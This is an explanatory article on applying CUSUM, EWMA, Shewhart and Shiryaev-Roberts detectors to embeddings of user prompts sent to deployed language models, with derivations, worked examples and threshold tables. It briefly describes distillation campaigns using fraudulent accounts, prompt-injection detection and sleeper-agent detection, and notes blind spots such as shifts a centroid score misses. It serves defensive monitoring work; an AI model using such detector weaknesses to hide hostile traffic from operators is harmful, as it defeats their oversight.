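# CUSUM and other sequential drift detectors on embeddings of user prompts

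## What is a prompt stream, and what counts as drift in it?

A prompt stream is the sequence of prompts that a deployed language model, such as one behind a chatbot or help desk, receives from its many users, in order of arrival. The stream's distribution is the proportion of each kind of prompt in it, such as factual questions, requests for help with an email, prompts containing code, and much finer categories. Drift is a change in that distribution. A drift detector is a statistical procedure that compares new prompts with earlier ones and raises an alarm when they differ by more than chance would explain. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is one of the oldest such procedures. E. S. Page published it in 1954 for industrial inspection, and it keeps a running total of the evidence for a change. There seems to be no published test of CUSUM on live prompts to a general-purpose model, so most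 of what follows relies on related cases such as product reviews, clinical notes and single conversations.

Drift is common. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*, which summarises a working paper from OpenAI and Harvard, the share of ChatGPT conversations that seek information rose from 14% to 24% in about a year, while the share for writing fell from 36% to 24%. By July 2025 users were sending roughly 2.5 billion messages a day, too many for anyone to notice such a change by reading them.

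### Embeddings and reference sets

A drift detector works on numbers, so an encoder first turns each prompt into an embedding. An embedding is a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers), and the encoder places texts of similar meaning close together. The documentation of Sentence Transformers, an open-source library of encoders, gives an example. Suppose three people send a chatbot the messages "The weather is lovely today", "It's so sunny outside!" and "He drove to the stadium". A compact encoder turns each into 384 numbers. The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little to do with each other. The two messages about the weather score 0.67, although they share almost no words. The stadium message scores 0.10 against the first and 0.14 against the second.

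A person can't interpret the 384 numbers individually. But a day's prompts form a cloud of points, and drift shows up as the cloud growing denser in one region and thinner in another.

To tell whether the cloud has changed, an operator compares it with an earlier one. A reference set, or calibration set, is a sample of prompts from a period the operator considers normal. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) require the set to consist of independent draws from the distribution before the change, separate from the monitored stream. The size needed depends on the method. In their experiments on text and image streams, which included data from a clinical note-taking system, as few as 30 items were enough to control false alarms. The monitoring company Seldon, whose software sets its alarm threshold by simulation,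 recommends a far larger set in *Online Drift Detection on the Wine Quality Dataset*, about ten times the number of observations that should pass, on average, before a false alarm.

The period a reference set covers matters as much as its size. If the set comes from August, the first homework questions of September count as drift. If an attack was already under way when the operator collected the set, the attack counts as normal traffic.

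### What a prompt-by-prompt filter misses

A guardrail is a filter or classifier outside the model that judges prompts, responses or conversations. The simplest kind judges each prompt by its text alone, regardless of how often that prompt arrives. It cannot detect the fall in writing requests from 36% to 24%, because a single prompt does not show the proportions of the stream. Every prompt in the later stream could have appeared in the earlier one and received the same verdict.

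The gap also matters for security. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns in which three rival labs used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its model Claude and train their own models on them. One typical prompt, which any paying customer might send, tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and to ground its insights in real data. The campaign becomes visible only in the stream as a whole, where hundreds of accounts working together send tens of thousands of versions of the prompt, all aimed at one particular skill of the model.

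An operator could count how many prompts the filter flags each hour and watch for a rise. This is itself stream monitoring, with the filter's verdict as the score, and it detects only changes that affect the flag rate. The data-analyst prompts probably would not affect it. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes the shift in outlook as moving from "Is this answer good?" to "Has the system's behavior changed?"

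The term "embedding drift" can be confusing because it also refers to something that a prompt-by-prompt filter measures. In *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use it for the distance between two versions of one text. They started with emails that contained prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text in the hope that an AI assistant will obey them. GPT-3.5 rewrote each email without the planted instructions. The drift score is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two versions' embeddings, and a high score marks an injection. On 51,603 test pairs, half of them harmless on both sides, accuracy ranged from 91% to 96% across four encoders that the team had first fine-tuned on such pairs. The method scores each pair separately and accumulates nothing from one text to the next, so the order of the pairs doesn't affect the results. It also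 needs a clean counterpart for every text, which live prompts don't come with.

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) similarly uses "semantic drift" to mean the distance between the embedding of one model response and the average embedding of a set of safe responses. A sequential detector could take such distances as input, but each distance describes a single response, not the stream.

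### Where drift comes from

Four quite different events can set off the same alarm.

User prompts change over time because topics come and go with school terms, elections and holidays, new groups of users arrive, and existing users learn what the model is good for. These changes can take anywhere from an afternoon to several months.

Sometimes the stream changes because the company has changed its product. A new button for summarising files, a higher limit on input length, or a template that wraps the user's words in extra instructions can alter the stream for every user on the day of release. A release can also redirect traffic that was already hostile. When Anthropic launched a new model during one of the campaigns, the laboratory running the campaign switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

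A third possibility is that the encoder has changed while the prompts have not. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) notes that replacing the encoder behind a search database normally requires re-encoding the whole collection. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) reports a similar problem: each new version of the system's embeddings may be incompatible with earlier ones. If a drift monitor compares new prompts with a reference set encoded by a different version, the comparison is worthless until someone re-encodes the reference set. Smaller changes in preprocessing, such as cutting long prompts at a different length, can have the same effect to a lesser degree.

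If an outside company hosts the encoder, the operator may not know when it changes. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring framework for search and recommendation systems, faces a similar problem because it uses a language model as a judge, and the supplier may replace that model without notice. The framework therefore stores the judge's identity with the results of every run. An operator could likewise store the encoder's version with every embedding. A changed encoder is not drift in the prompts, but the operator cannot tell the two apart from the embeddings alone.

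Finally, there is the hostile campaign, in which someone sends many related prompts over time, often from several accounts, and has a strong incentive to make them look like ordinary traffic.

### Change is not the same as harm

A detector responds to change, whatever the cause. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) treats detecting a shift and determining whether it is harmful as separate tasks for machine-learning systems in general. A harmless surge in requests for holiday recipes can raise an alarm, while abuse that has continued at a steady rate since before the reference period will not. An operator also cannot judge a change by its appearance. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) points out that changes that seem benign can badly damage a model's performance.

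*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026), which appeared at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July, studies how much ordinary drift harms a language model's performance. It uses WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who shared their data in return for free access to OpenAI's models. Seegmiller and Preum kept the first prompt and first answer from each of 479,000 English conversations dating from April 2023 to May 2024. From these they built 192 settings, each of which pairs training prompts from one source with test prompts from another. The test prompts came from a later period in 64 settings, from a different group of users in 56, and from a different place, such as Tokyo instead of California, in 72. Users were grouped by how early they had started and how much they wrote.

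The settings drew on 27 distinct training sets. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on each set, producing 81 models. They compared each one with the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from the same source as the test prompts. Both models answered 100 test prompts per setting, and GPT-4o picked the better answer or declared a tie. The table gives the average results for the models with mismatched training, along with MAUVE, a measure of similarity between two collections of text, computed from embeddings. A score of 1 means the collections are alike, and 0 means they have almost nothing in common. Random samples of WildChat score 0.96 against each other.

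| What differed | Settings | MAUVE | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The "73% average loss" in the paper's abstract is the average share of these head-to-head comparisons that the mismatched model lost. It doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 73%, since a model can lose most of its comparisons by narrow margins. For drift over time, the kind that a stream monitor is most likely to encounter, the result is much milder, with the mismatched model losing 44% of comparisons and winning 37%.

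The table also shows that the size of a shift is a poor predictor of how much it harms performance. By MAUVE, user groups differ less than time periods do, yet models mismatched by user group lost about twice as often as those mismatched by time. Part of that gap may come from the design. In the time settings, the rival was trained on everything up to and including the test month, which covers the older model's entire training period, so the two models shared much of their training data. In the other settings, the two training sets came from separate populations. The comparison is fairer within the time settings, where the shift and the older model's losses both tended to grow as its training data aged.

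Real prompts do drift, and Seegmiller and Preum measured the drift with 1,000 prompts on each side of the comparison. They did not run a detector, so their study does not show how soon one would have raised an alarm.

### Batch comparisons and sequential detectors

Their method was a batch comparison, which computes how far apart two finished samples are and gives one verdict. An operator who compares last week's prompts with this week's does the same. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this general type that Microsoft runs on live traffic. It serves an office suite with hundreds of millions of users, whose prompts the developers may not read. The system labels each interaction on 21 dimensions inside a protected environment, and only the labels leave it. A language model assigns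 17 of the labels, such as intent, tone and output format, and ordinary code computes the other four, such as word count and query language. Daily totals of the labels show how well the company's test sets match real use. One hand-built set of spreadsheet tasks scored 0.28 against a week of traffic from April 2026, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. The system uses neither embeddings nor a sequential test, but it shows that drift can be measured at that scale.

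Choosing a batch size involves a trade-off between sensitivity and delay. Seldon explains that noise hides slight drift in a small batch, while a large batch takes so long to fill that even severe drift goes unnoticed until the next test. With weekly batches, a change on Monday morning can't be detected for most of a week.

A sequential detector avoids the wait by making a decision after every prompt. Simply repeating the batch test that often would cause too many false alarms. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm gives one about every 20 weeks if it runs weekly, but about every 20 prompts if it runs on every prompt and the results are independent. In practice, successive tests share most of their data, so their results are correlated and the true rate is hard to work out. Sequential methods therefore use quantities that describe the whole run instead of the error rate of a single test.

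The change point is the moment when the distribution changes. The operator does not know when or whether it will occur. An alarm before the change point is a false alarm. The average run length (ARL), which Cobb and colleagues call the expected run time, is the expected number of prompts before a false alarm in a stream whose distribution never changes. Detection delay is the expected number of prompts between the change point and the alarm. Published delays are not always comparable, because Zhou and colleagues average over runs with one particular change, while Cobb and colleagues take the worst case over all possible changes and change points.

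For a service that receives 100,000 prompts a day, an ARL of one million means a false alarm every ten days on average, though the time between alarms varies widely. If false alarms are equally likely at every step, as Cobb and colleagues aim for, there is about a 10% chance of one on the first day and a 63% chance within the first ten days. At this service, a detection delay of 5,000 prompts lasts a little over an hour. The operator can make false alarms rarer by requiring more evidence for an alarm, but real changes then take longer to detect.

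## How does CUSUM decide that something has changed?

CUSUM adds up single numbers, so the operator first reduces each embedding to one score, such as its distance from the average of the reference set. Suppose the operator then standardises the scores by subtracting the reference set's mean score and dividing by the standard deviation of its scores, a measure of spread written as σ (sigma). Ordinary prompts then score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the average later rises to 1, that is a one-sigma shift.

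Detecting such a shift takes more than one score, because about one in six ordinary prompts scores above 1 when scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). CUSUM is a rule for adding up the evidence from many scores when nobody knows which prompt to start from.

### The evidence in one score

The log-likelihood ratio measures how strongly a score z favours "changed" over "unchanged". Write f0 for the probability density of scores before the change and f1 for the density afterwards. Then

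ℓ(z) = ln( f1(z) / f0(z) )

If the scores are normal and their mean moves from 0 to δ while their spread stays the same, this simplifies to

ℓ(z) = δ × (z − δ/2)

For a one-sigma shift, δ is 1 and the log-likelihood ratio for a score z is z − 0.5. A score of 1.6 gives 1.1, and since e^1.1 is about 3, that score is about three times as likely after the change as before it. A score of −0.4 gives −0.9, which makes it about 0.4 times as likely. A score of 0.5, halfway between the two means, is equally likely before and after the change.

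Because these ratios are logarithms, we can add them to combine the evidence from several independent scores. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, that the average of ℓ is negative before the change and positive after it. The sum therefore tends to fall until the change and rise afterwards. The average after the change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different the two distributions are. For a shift of δ in normal scores, it equals δ²/2.

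In the 1940s Abraham Wald built a test on this sum. For example, an inspector might examine items one at a time to decide whether a batch of goods is sound or faulty. The inspector adds up the log-likelihood ratios and stops when the total reaches an upper threshold ("faulty") or a lower one ("sound"). With an upper threshold of a, the chance of calling a sound batch faulty is at most e^−a, so a threshold of 3 limits it to about 5%. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) recounts that Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer items on average, whether the batch is sound or faulty.

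### From Wald's test to Page's rule

Wald's test assumes that every observation comes from the same distribution, but a prompt stream can change partway through. The evidence from a long ordinary period before the change then outweighs the evidence of the change. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day and its operator watches for a one-sigma shift. Before the shift, the sum falls by 0.5 per prompt on average, so after one ordinary day it is about −500,000. If the shift then occurs, the sum rises by 0.5 per prompt on average and takes another whole day to return to zero.

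Page's 1954 rule avoids this. Bartroff and Tartakovsky show that it amounts to starting a new Wald test at every observation and raising an alarm when any of them reaches the upper threshold. The tests have no lower threshold because monitoring never requires deciding that the stream will stay unchanged permanently.

That seems to call for a million running tests a day, but one number is enough. Each new score adds the same amount to every test under way, so the test with the highest total keeps its lead. Its only possible rival is a test that has not yet begun, whose total is 0. Whenever the leader drops below 0, the fresh test takes its place. The highest total, W, therefore follows a simple recursion from a starting value of 0:

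W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + ℓ(z_t))

For normal scores, dividing everything by δ gives the form that engineers use:

W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + z_t − k), with an alarm when W_t reaches h

Here k is the tolerance and h is the threshold. The reset at zero throws away accumulated evidence that the stream was ordinary, since that evidence is irrelevant to whether it is ordinary now.

The derivation also sets k to δ/2, half the shift the operator wants to catch. The total then tends to fall by δ/2 per score before the change and rise by δ/2 per score after it. If k were 0, the total would not tend to fall before the change, and chance alone would soon carry it to the threshold. If k were δ, the total would not tend to rise after the change. *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture (Bourazas, 2026), gives k = 0.5 as the common default, which suits a shift of one standard deviation.

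This total responds only to a rise in the scores. To catch a fall as well, the operator runs a second total with the sign of each score reversed. If both have the same ARL, the pair produces false alarms about twice as often as either one alone.

### A worked example

Suppose k = 0.5 and h = 3, and seven scores arrive.

| Prompt | Score | Score minus k | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
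| 2 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.6 |

The first two scores would take the total below 0, so it stays at 0. It then climbs and triggers the alarm at the seventh prompt. No individual score is remarkable, since about one ordinary prompt in 18 would score above the highest, 1.6.

The table can also be used to estimate when the change happened. The total was last zero after the second prompt, so the estimated change point is the third. This works because, as Xie and colleagues explain, the plain sum of log-likelihood ratios reaches its lowest point at roughly the moment of the change, and W is the height of the sum above that point. Under the assumed distributions, the starting point that gives the highest total is also the maximum likelihood estimate of the change point, meaning the one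 that makes the observed scores most probable.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* plots the same turn. The plain sum of deviations from a target of 50 stays near zero for seven samples and begins to climb at the eighth, where the process mean increased. The plot has no formal limit, so a reader must judge by eye whether the sum has climbed far enough to signal a change, a judgement that the threshold h replaces.

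An operator can use the date of the last reset to decide which prompts to read first. The date is less precise for small shifts because they call for a small k, which lets an ordinary run of scores keep the total above zero for hundreds of prompts. If a change begins during such a run, the last reset may come hundreds of prompts before it.

### Choosing the threshold

To choose h, an operator needs the ARL and the detection delay for each candidate value. The statistician David Siegmund published an approximation in 1985 that gives both. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) adopts it for its simplicity and notes that other specialists had recommended it too. For independent normal scores with a standard deviation of 1, the expected number of scores before an alarm is about

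( e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1 ) / (2Δ²), where Δ = actual shift − k and b = h + 1.166

When the shift equals k, Δ is 0 and the formula becomes b². The 1.166 corrects for scores arriving in separate steps. The underlying formula describes a total that moves continuously and meets each boundary exactly, but the total in the example jumped from 2.9 to 3.6 and overshot the threshold.

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, an unchanged stream has a shift of 0, so Δ is −0.5 and b is 6.166. The formula gives (e^6.166 − 6.166 − 1) / 0.5, or about 940 prompts between false alarms. After a one-sigma shift, Δ is +0.5 and the formula gives (e^−6.166 + 6.166 − 1) / 0.5, or about 10 prompts until the alarm.

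CUSUM is practical on a large stream because raising h lengthens the ARL much faster than the delay. Before a change, the exponential term dominates, so the ARL grows exponentially with h. After a change, the term nearly vanishes, so the delay grows only linearly with h. With k = 0.5, each unit added to h multiplies the ARL by about 2.7 and adds two prompts to the delay for a one-sigma shift. Raising h from 5 to about 14.3 lengthens the ARL from 940 prompts to 10 million, while the delay rises from 10 prompts to 29.

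The next table converts these settings into time for a service with a million evenly spaced prompts a day and adds a setting designed for a shift of 0.1 sigma.

| k | h | Average time to a false alarm | Delay for a one-sigma shift | Delay for a 0.1-sigma shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 940 prompts (81 seconds) | 10 prompts (0.9 seconds) | 415 prompts (36 seconds) |
| 0.5 | 14.3 | 10 million prompts (10 days) | 29 prompts (2.5 seconds) | over 700,000 prompts (more than 17 hours) |
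| 0.05 | 107 | 10 million prompts (10 days) | 113 prompts (10 seconds) | 1,960 prompts (under 3 minutes) |

On this stream, the first setting would produce more than 1,000 false alarms a day, though it would suit a factory that takes a few measurements an hour. The other two settings produce one false alarm every ten days on average, but they use different values of k. Bourazas notes that a small k suits small shifts and reacts slowly to large ones, while a large k does the reverse. On a busy stream, setting k too low for a one-sigma shift delays detection by about seven seconds, while setting it too high for a 0.1-sigma shift delays detection by most of a day, because the total still tends to fall after the change and reaches the threshold only by chance.

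Small shifts are also more likely than large ones. A one-sigma shift means the average prompt has moved by a full standard deviation, which would take a very large change in the traffic. If hostile prompts score three sigma above ordinary ones but make up 1% of the stream, they raise the average by only 0.03 sigma.

These delays are averages, and single runs vary widely. Xie and colleagues simulate a stream whose mean rises by 0.1 sigma at the 500th observation, a change too small to see in a plot of the raw data. Their CUSUM adds up log-likelihood ratios and raises an alarm when the total reaches 2, which corresponds to k = 0.05 and h = 20. It detects the change after 60 observations. Siegmund's formula gives an average delay of about 250 observations when the total starts at zero, so this run was faster than average. When they halve the threshold, CUSUM raises a false alarm at observation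 112 on the same data.

Siegmund's formula is good enough for planning, but software can calculate the ARL more accurately. According to *Statistical Details for Average Run Length* (2026), the statistics package JMP does this by solving an integral equation numerically. JMP also offers a head start, in which the total begins above zero. This shortens the delay when the fault is already present at the start, as it may be when an operator restarts the detector after an incomplete fix, but it raises the risk of an early false alarm. Both Siegmund's formula and the integral equation require a known score distribution, and real scores are rarely normal, so an operator has to calibrate h on reference data.

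### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Page wanted a rule that was easy to use and worked well. Neither he nor the earlier pioneer Walter Shewhart set out to find a provably optimal rule, according to Veeravalli and Banerjee's *Quickest Change Detection* (2012). The proof that CUSUM is hard to beat came 17 years after Page proposed it.

No rule can have the shortest delay for every possible change point. For example, a rule that is very sensitive only in its first hour will detect a change quickly during that hour but slowly afterward. In *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, Lorden (1971) therefore judged each rule by its worst-case delay over every possible change point and every sequence of scores that might have come before it. The best rule is the one with the smallest worst-case delay among all rules with an ARL of at least some chosen number γ.

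CUSUM takes longest to raise an alarm, on average, when the total is exactly zero as the change begins, because the total can never be lower than that. Veeravalli and Banerjee point out that this makes the worst-case delay easy to simulate by starting from zero with the change already in effect. The delays in the table above are for this case.

Lorden proved that, as γ grows, no rule can have a worst-case delay much below

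ln(γ) / KL divergence

and that CUSUM attains this limit. Half of the argument rests on the picture of a new Wald test at every observation. If a single test has a probability of at most α of ever raising a false alarm, then starting one at every observation gives an ARL of at least 1/α. A threshold of ln(γ) on the sum of log-likelihood ratios therefore guarantees an ARL of at least γ. The harder half shows that no other rule can do better.

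The guarantee is conservative. For an ARL of 10 million and a one-sigma shift, it requires a threshold of 16.1, while Siegmund's approximation gives 14.3. The higher threshold adds fewer than four prompts of delay and, by the same approximation, raises the ARL to about 64 million.

The KL divergence of a normal shift is δ²/2, so under this limit halving the shift quadruples the delay. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 5 prompts to the delay for a one-sigma shift and about 460 for a 0.1-sigma shift. The limit describes very large γ and leaves out constants, so it is better for seeing how delay scales than for predicting the delay itself. For an ARL of 10 million, it gives 32 prompts at one sigma and 3,200 at 0.1 sigma, while Siegmund's formula gives 29 and 1,960.

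Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, showed that γ need not be large. For any γ, if the threshold makes CUSUM's ARL exactly γ, no rule with an ARL of at least γ has a smaller worst-case delay. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) describes this worst-case delay as the longest average delay, guaranteed regardless of how the observations behaved before the change.

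Lorden's criterion may seem too pessimistic for a factory, where breakdowns aren't timed for the worst moment. In 1985, Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* studied a milder criterion, which takes the worst change point but averages over the observations before it. Later work by Moustakides, summarised by Veeravalli and Banerjee, interprets the two criteria in a way that suits security. Lorden's is the delay against an adversary who sees the observations and picks the worst moment to make the change, while Pollak's is the delay against one who knows how well the detector performs but can't see the observations. Most attackers on a language model are like Pollak's adversary, since they can't see other users' prompts. CUSUM's delay is the same under both criteria.

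Both optimality theorems assume that the observations are independent and that the operator knows their distributions before and after the change. The first assumption fits prompt streams poorly, because one user sends several related prompts in a row and automated accounts send them in bursts. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) reviews Tze Leung Lai's 1998 extension to observations that depend on earlier ones. Under certain regularity conditions, CUSUM remains optimal for large γ if each log-likelihood ratio takes the earlier observations into account. The operator must then know how each score depends on earlier scores, both before and after the change.

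The second assumption causes more trouble because a reference set can supply the distribution before the change, but nobody knows in advance how the scores of the next campaign will be distributed. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) calls the theory settled when both distributions are known, and stresses that the optimality results concern the true log-likelihood ratio. An operator who feeds some other score into the recursion still gets a usable detector, but the theorems no longer show that it is optimal. The theorems also don't cover the step from embedding to score, and even an optimal CUSUM can't recover information lost in that step.

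*A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (Yu, Madrid Padilla and colleagues, 2020) studies the case where the operator knows neither the old mean nor the new one. Its detector divides the data so far at every possible point and compares the averages on either side. The delay still scales with the inverse square of the shift, as in Lorden's formula. However, the stream must run long enough before the change to establish the old mean, and the detector has to go back over past observations at each step, whereas Page's recursion updates a single number. A large reference set shortens the run needed before the change, which is one reason prompt monitors rely on one.

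### Three other rules

Shewhart's chart, the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) and the Shiryaev-Roberts rule can all monitor the same scores. The table gives the version of each that detects a rise.

| Rule | Quantity to compute | Alarm when | Shift it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart | z_t | z_t ≥ L | Sudden and large, several sigma |
| EWMA | A_t = λz_t + (1 − λ)A_(t−1) | A_t ≥ L√(λ/(2 − λ)) | Small and lasting; the smaller the shift, the smaller λ should be |
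| CUSUM | W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + z_t − k) | W_t ≥ h | Lasting, of about 2k |
| Shiryaev-Roberts | R_t = (1 + R_(t−1)) × e^ℓ(z_t) | R_t ≥ B | Lasting, of the assumed size δ, especially late in a long run |

The Shewhart chart, from the 1920s and 1930s, judges each score separately. A guardrail that blocks every prompt above a cut-off works the same way, and both are slow to detect small shifts. For an ARL of 10 million on normal scores, the cut-off L must be about 5.2 sigma. After a one-sigma shift, the chart then takes about 75,000 prompts on average to raise an alarm, compared with 29 for CUSUM. The Shewhart chart is faster for a six-sigma shift, usually raising an alarm at the first or second prompt, while CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 14.3 typically takes three. Xie and colleagues cite a proof that, for a given rate of false alarms, a Shewhart chart on the log-likelihood ratio has the highest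 probability of detecting a change at the first observation after it.

The EWMA averages all the scores so far but gives older ones less weight. Its parameter λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest score. With λ = 0.1, a score from ten prompts ago counts about a third as much as the latest. At λ = 1, the average is the latest score, and the rule becomes a Shewhart chart.

Textbooks usually recommend a λ between 0.05 and 0.3, but that range is meant for factory data. With λ = 0.1, the average has a standard deviation of 0.23 in an unchanged stream, which hides a 0.1-sigma shift. With λ = 0.001, the standard deviation is 0.022, and the same shift is more than four times as large. The average then takes a few thousand prompts to catch up with a change, but a busy service receives that many in minutes. The EWMA has no reset, so if a change begins just after a run of low scores, the average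 starts below zero and has further to climb. Its advantage is that an operator can read it directly as a recent average score.

The Shiryaev-Roberts rule is the one most similar to CUSUM, but it adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible change points, whereas CUSUM keeps only the log-likelihood ratio for the most likely one. On the seven scores of the worked example, with δ = 1, the sum R is 0.7, 0.7, 3.1, 6.1, 21, 50 and 103. With a threshold of B = 100, the rule raises an alarm at the seventh prompt, as CUSUM did.

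The threshold B is easy to choose because the ARL is always at least B. In an unchanged stream, R grows by exactly 1 per observation on average, so the ARL equals the expected value of R at the alarm. That value is at least B because R must reach B to trigger the alarm. Recent betting detectors use guarantees of the same kind.

The rule comes from work by Albert Shiryaev, who treated the change point as random, with the same small probability of a change at every step. Pollak and later authors studied the limit as that probability goes to zero, which gives the formula in the table. The delay of Shiryaev-Roberts approaches the same ln(γ) / KL divergence as that of CUSUM. Bartroff and Tartakovsky cite a comparison in which CUSUM has the shorter average delay if the change comes early in the run, and Shiryaev-Roberts if it comes late. A prompt monitor with a false alarm every ten days will usually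 have been running for days when a real change arrives, which slightly favours Shiryaev-Roberts.

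## How is an embedding turned into a number that CUSUM can add up?

A typical embedding holds 384 or 768 numbers, but Page's recursion takes one number per prompt. The rule that reduces the embedding to a score determines which changes CUSUM can detect, because CUSUM misses changes that leave the average score the same. According to Xie, no single score suits every system, but one sequence of numbers can often summarise a complicated workflow.

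### Distance to the centroid

The centroid c is the average of the n embeddings in the reference set, and the simplest score is the distance from it to the new embedding x:

c = (x_1 + … + x_n) / n, score = ‖x − c‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026) uses a closely related score. For data with several features, it runs CUSUM on the length of the feature vector.

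The distance rises when prompts become more unusual, such as when many of them are gibberish. It misses changes that leave prompts as far from the centroid as before. Suppose half the reference prompts ask for recipes and half ask for code, and each half forms a tight group. The centroid lies midway between the two groups, so if recipes grow to 90% of the stream, the average distance does not change. A prompt halfway between recipes and code would count as the most typical, although the reference set contains no such prompts.

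Many encoders produce embeddings of length 1, which limits the score further. The squared distance between an embedding x and the centroid c is then 1 + ‖c‖² − 2(x·c), where x·c is the sum of the products of matching entries. Only x·c varies from prompt to prompt, so the score depends only on the embedding's position along the line through the origin and the centroid. If the average embedding moves at right angles to that line, the average squared distance stays the same.

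### Mahalanobis distance

Plain distance treats all directions alike, although reference embeddings spread widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. The Mahalanobis distance measures each departure relative to the normal spread in its direction:

d² = (x − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − c)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together in the reference set. *AP-OOD* (2026), which detects unusual inputs to language models, rewrites the distance as a sum over directions. The natural directions are the principal components, which are perpendicular to one another and ordered by how much the reference embeddings vary along them. The operator measures the departure along each component, divides it by the standard deviation along that component, squares the result and adds up the squares. The division is called whitening, and it gives the reference embeddings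 a variance of 1 in every direction.

*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) compared the two distances on single queries outside a dialogue system's domain, and Mahalanobis distance performed much better. However, whitening does not solve the problem of the recipes and the code, since both groups remain equally far from the centre. *Rainproof* (2022) found the same weakness when applying Mahalanobis distance to text generators, because the distance assumes a single group and their internal features form several. For text classifiers, the usual remedy is to fit a separate Mahalanobis score to each class. A prompt monitor could do the same for each cluster of its reference set.

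Whitening also needs a large reference set. With more dimensions than samples, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse (Malinas, Song and colleagues, *High-Dimensional Sequential Change Detection*, 2025), so the 30 items that were enough for Zhou and colleagues' detector could not whiten 768 dimensions. Even with enough samples, some directions may have almost no variance, and dividing by that variance would magnify rounding errors. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) therefore discards directions whose variance is below about 10⁻⁷.

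A less obvious mistake is to standardise the score on the same prompts used to estimate the covariance matrix. Suppose an operator whitens 768-dimensional embeddings with 2,500 reference prompts. The squared distances of those prompts average 768, whatever their distribution. If the embeddings are normally distributed, new prompts from an unchanged stream average about 1,110, because the whitening is fitted to random variation in the reference sample. CUSUM would raise a false alarm within a few prompts. With 100,000 reference prompts the gap shrinks to about 0.15 standard deviations, which would still cause false alarms in a detector designed for shifts of 0.1. The operator can avoid this by whitening with one part of the reference set and measuring the mean and spread of the scores on another.

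But real embeddings don't follow a normal distribution. In *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026) whitened the embeddings of 5,000 images and their captions from CLIP, which encodes both images and text. The lengths of the whitened vectors varied six to eight times as much as those of normal data with the same covariance. Normal theory gives a threshold that 1% of items should exceed, but 31% of the images and 33% of the captions did. The score still ranked items usefully, so they recommend keeping it and setting thresholds from its observed distribution.

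Whitening also changes how much each direction contributes to the score. Before whitening, the leading directions carry about two thirds of the squared length of an embedding. Afterwards every direction counts equally, and the leading ones' share falls to between 9% and 27%, depending on the encoder. The score therefore depends mostly on directions in which the reference data barely vary. In a test with images from other datasets, detection relied on these minor directions. For CLIP, with the COCO photographs as the normal set, they reached an AUC of 0.90, while the leading directions reached 0.41. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal item scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.) An operator who keeps only the leading principal components to save computation may therefore discard the information needed for detection. However, the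 result concerns single images of unfamiliar kinds, and a change in the mix of ordinary topics could well show up in the leading directions.

### Projection and the cost of not knowing the direction

An operator who has prompts from an earlier campaign can look for more of the same. The natural direction runs from the centroid of the reference set to the average of the hostile prompts. Write y for a whitened embedding, and δ for the shift the operator expects in the average of y. For normal data, *Sequential Detection of Transient Signals in High Dimensional Data Stream* (2022) gives a log-likelihood ratio that amounts, for one observation, to

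ℓ(y) = δ·y − ‖δ‖²/2

Dividing by ‖δ‖ gives the projection of y on the chosen direction minus half the size of the shift. This is the CUSUM increment with k set to half the shift, as before. If the data are normal and the chosen direction is correct, Lorden's and Moustakides's theorems apply in full.

The projection misses any shift at right angles to its direction. If the true shift is at an angle θ to that direction, the score moves by only cos θ times the size of the shift. At 60 degrees, the score moves by half the size of the shift, which roughly quadruples the detection delay.

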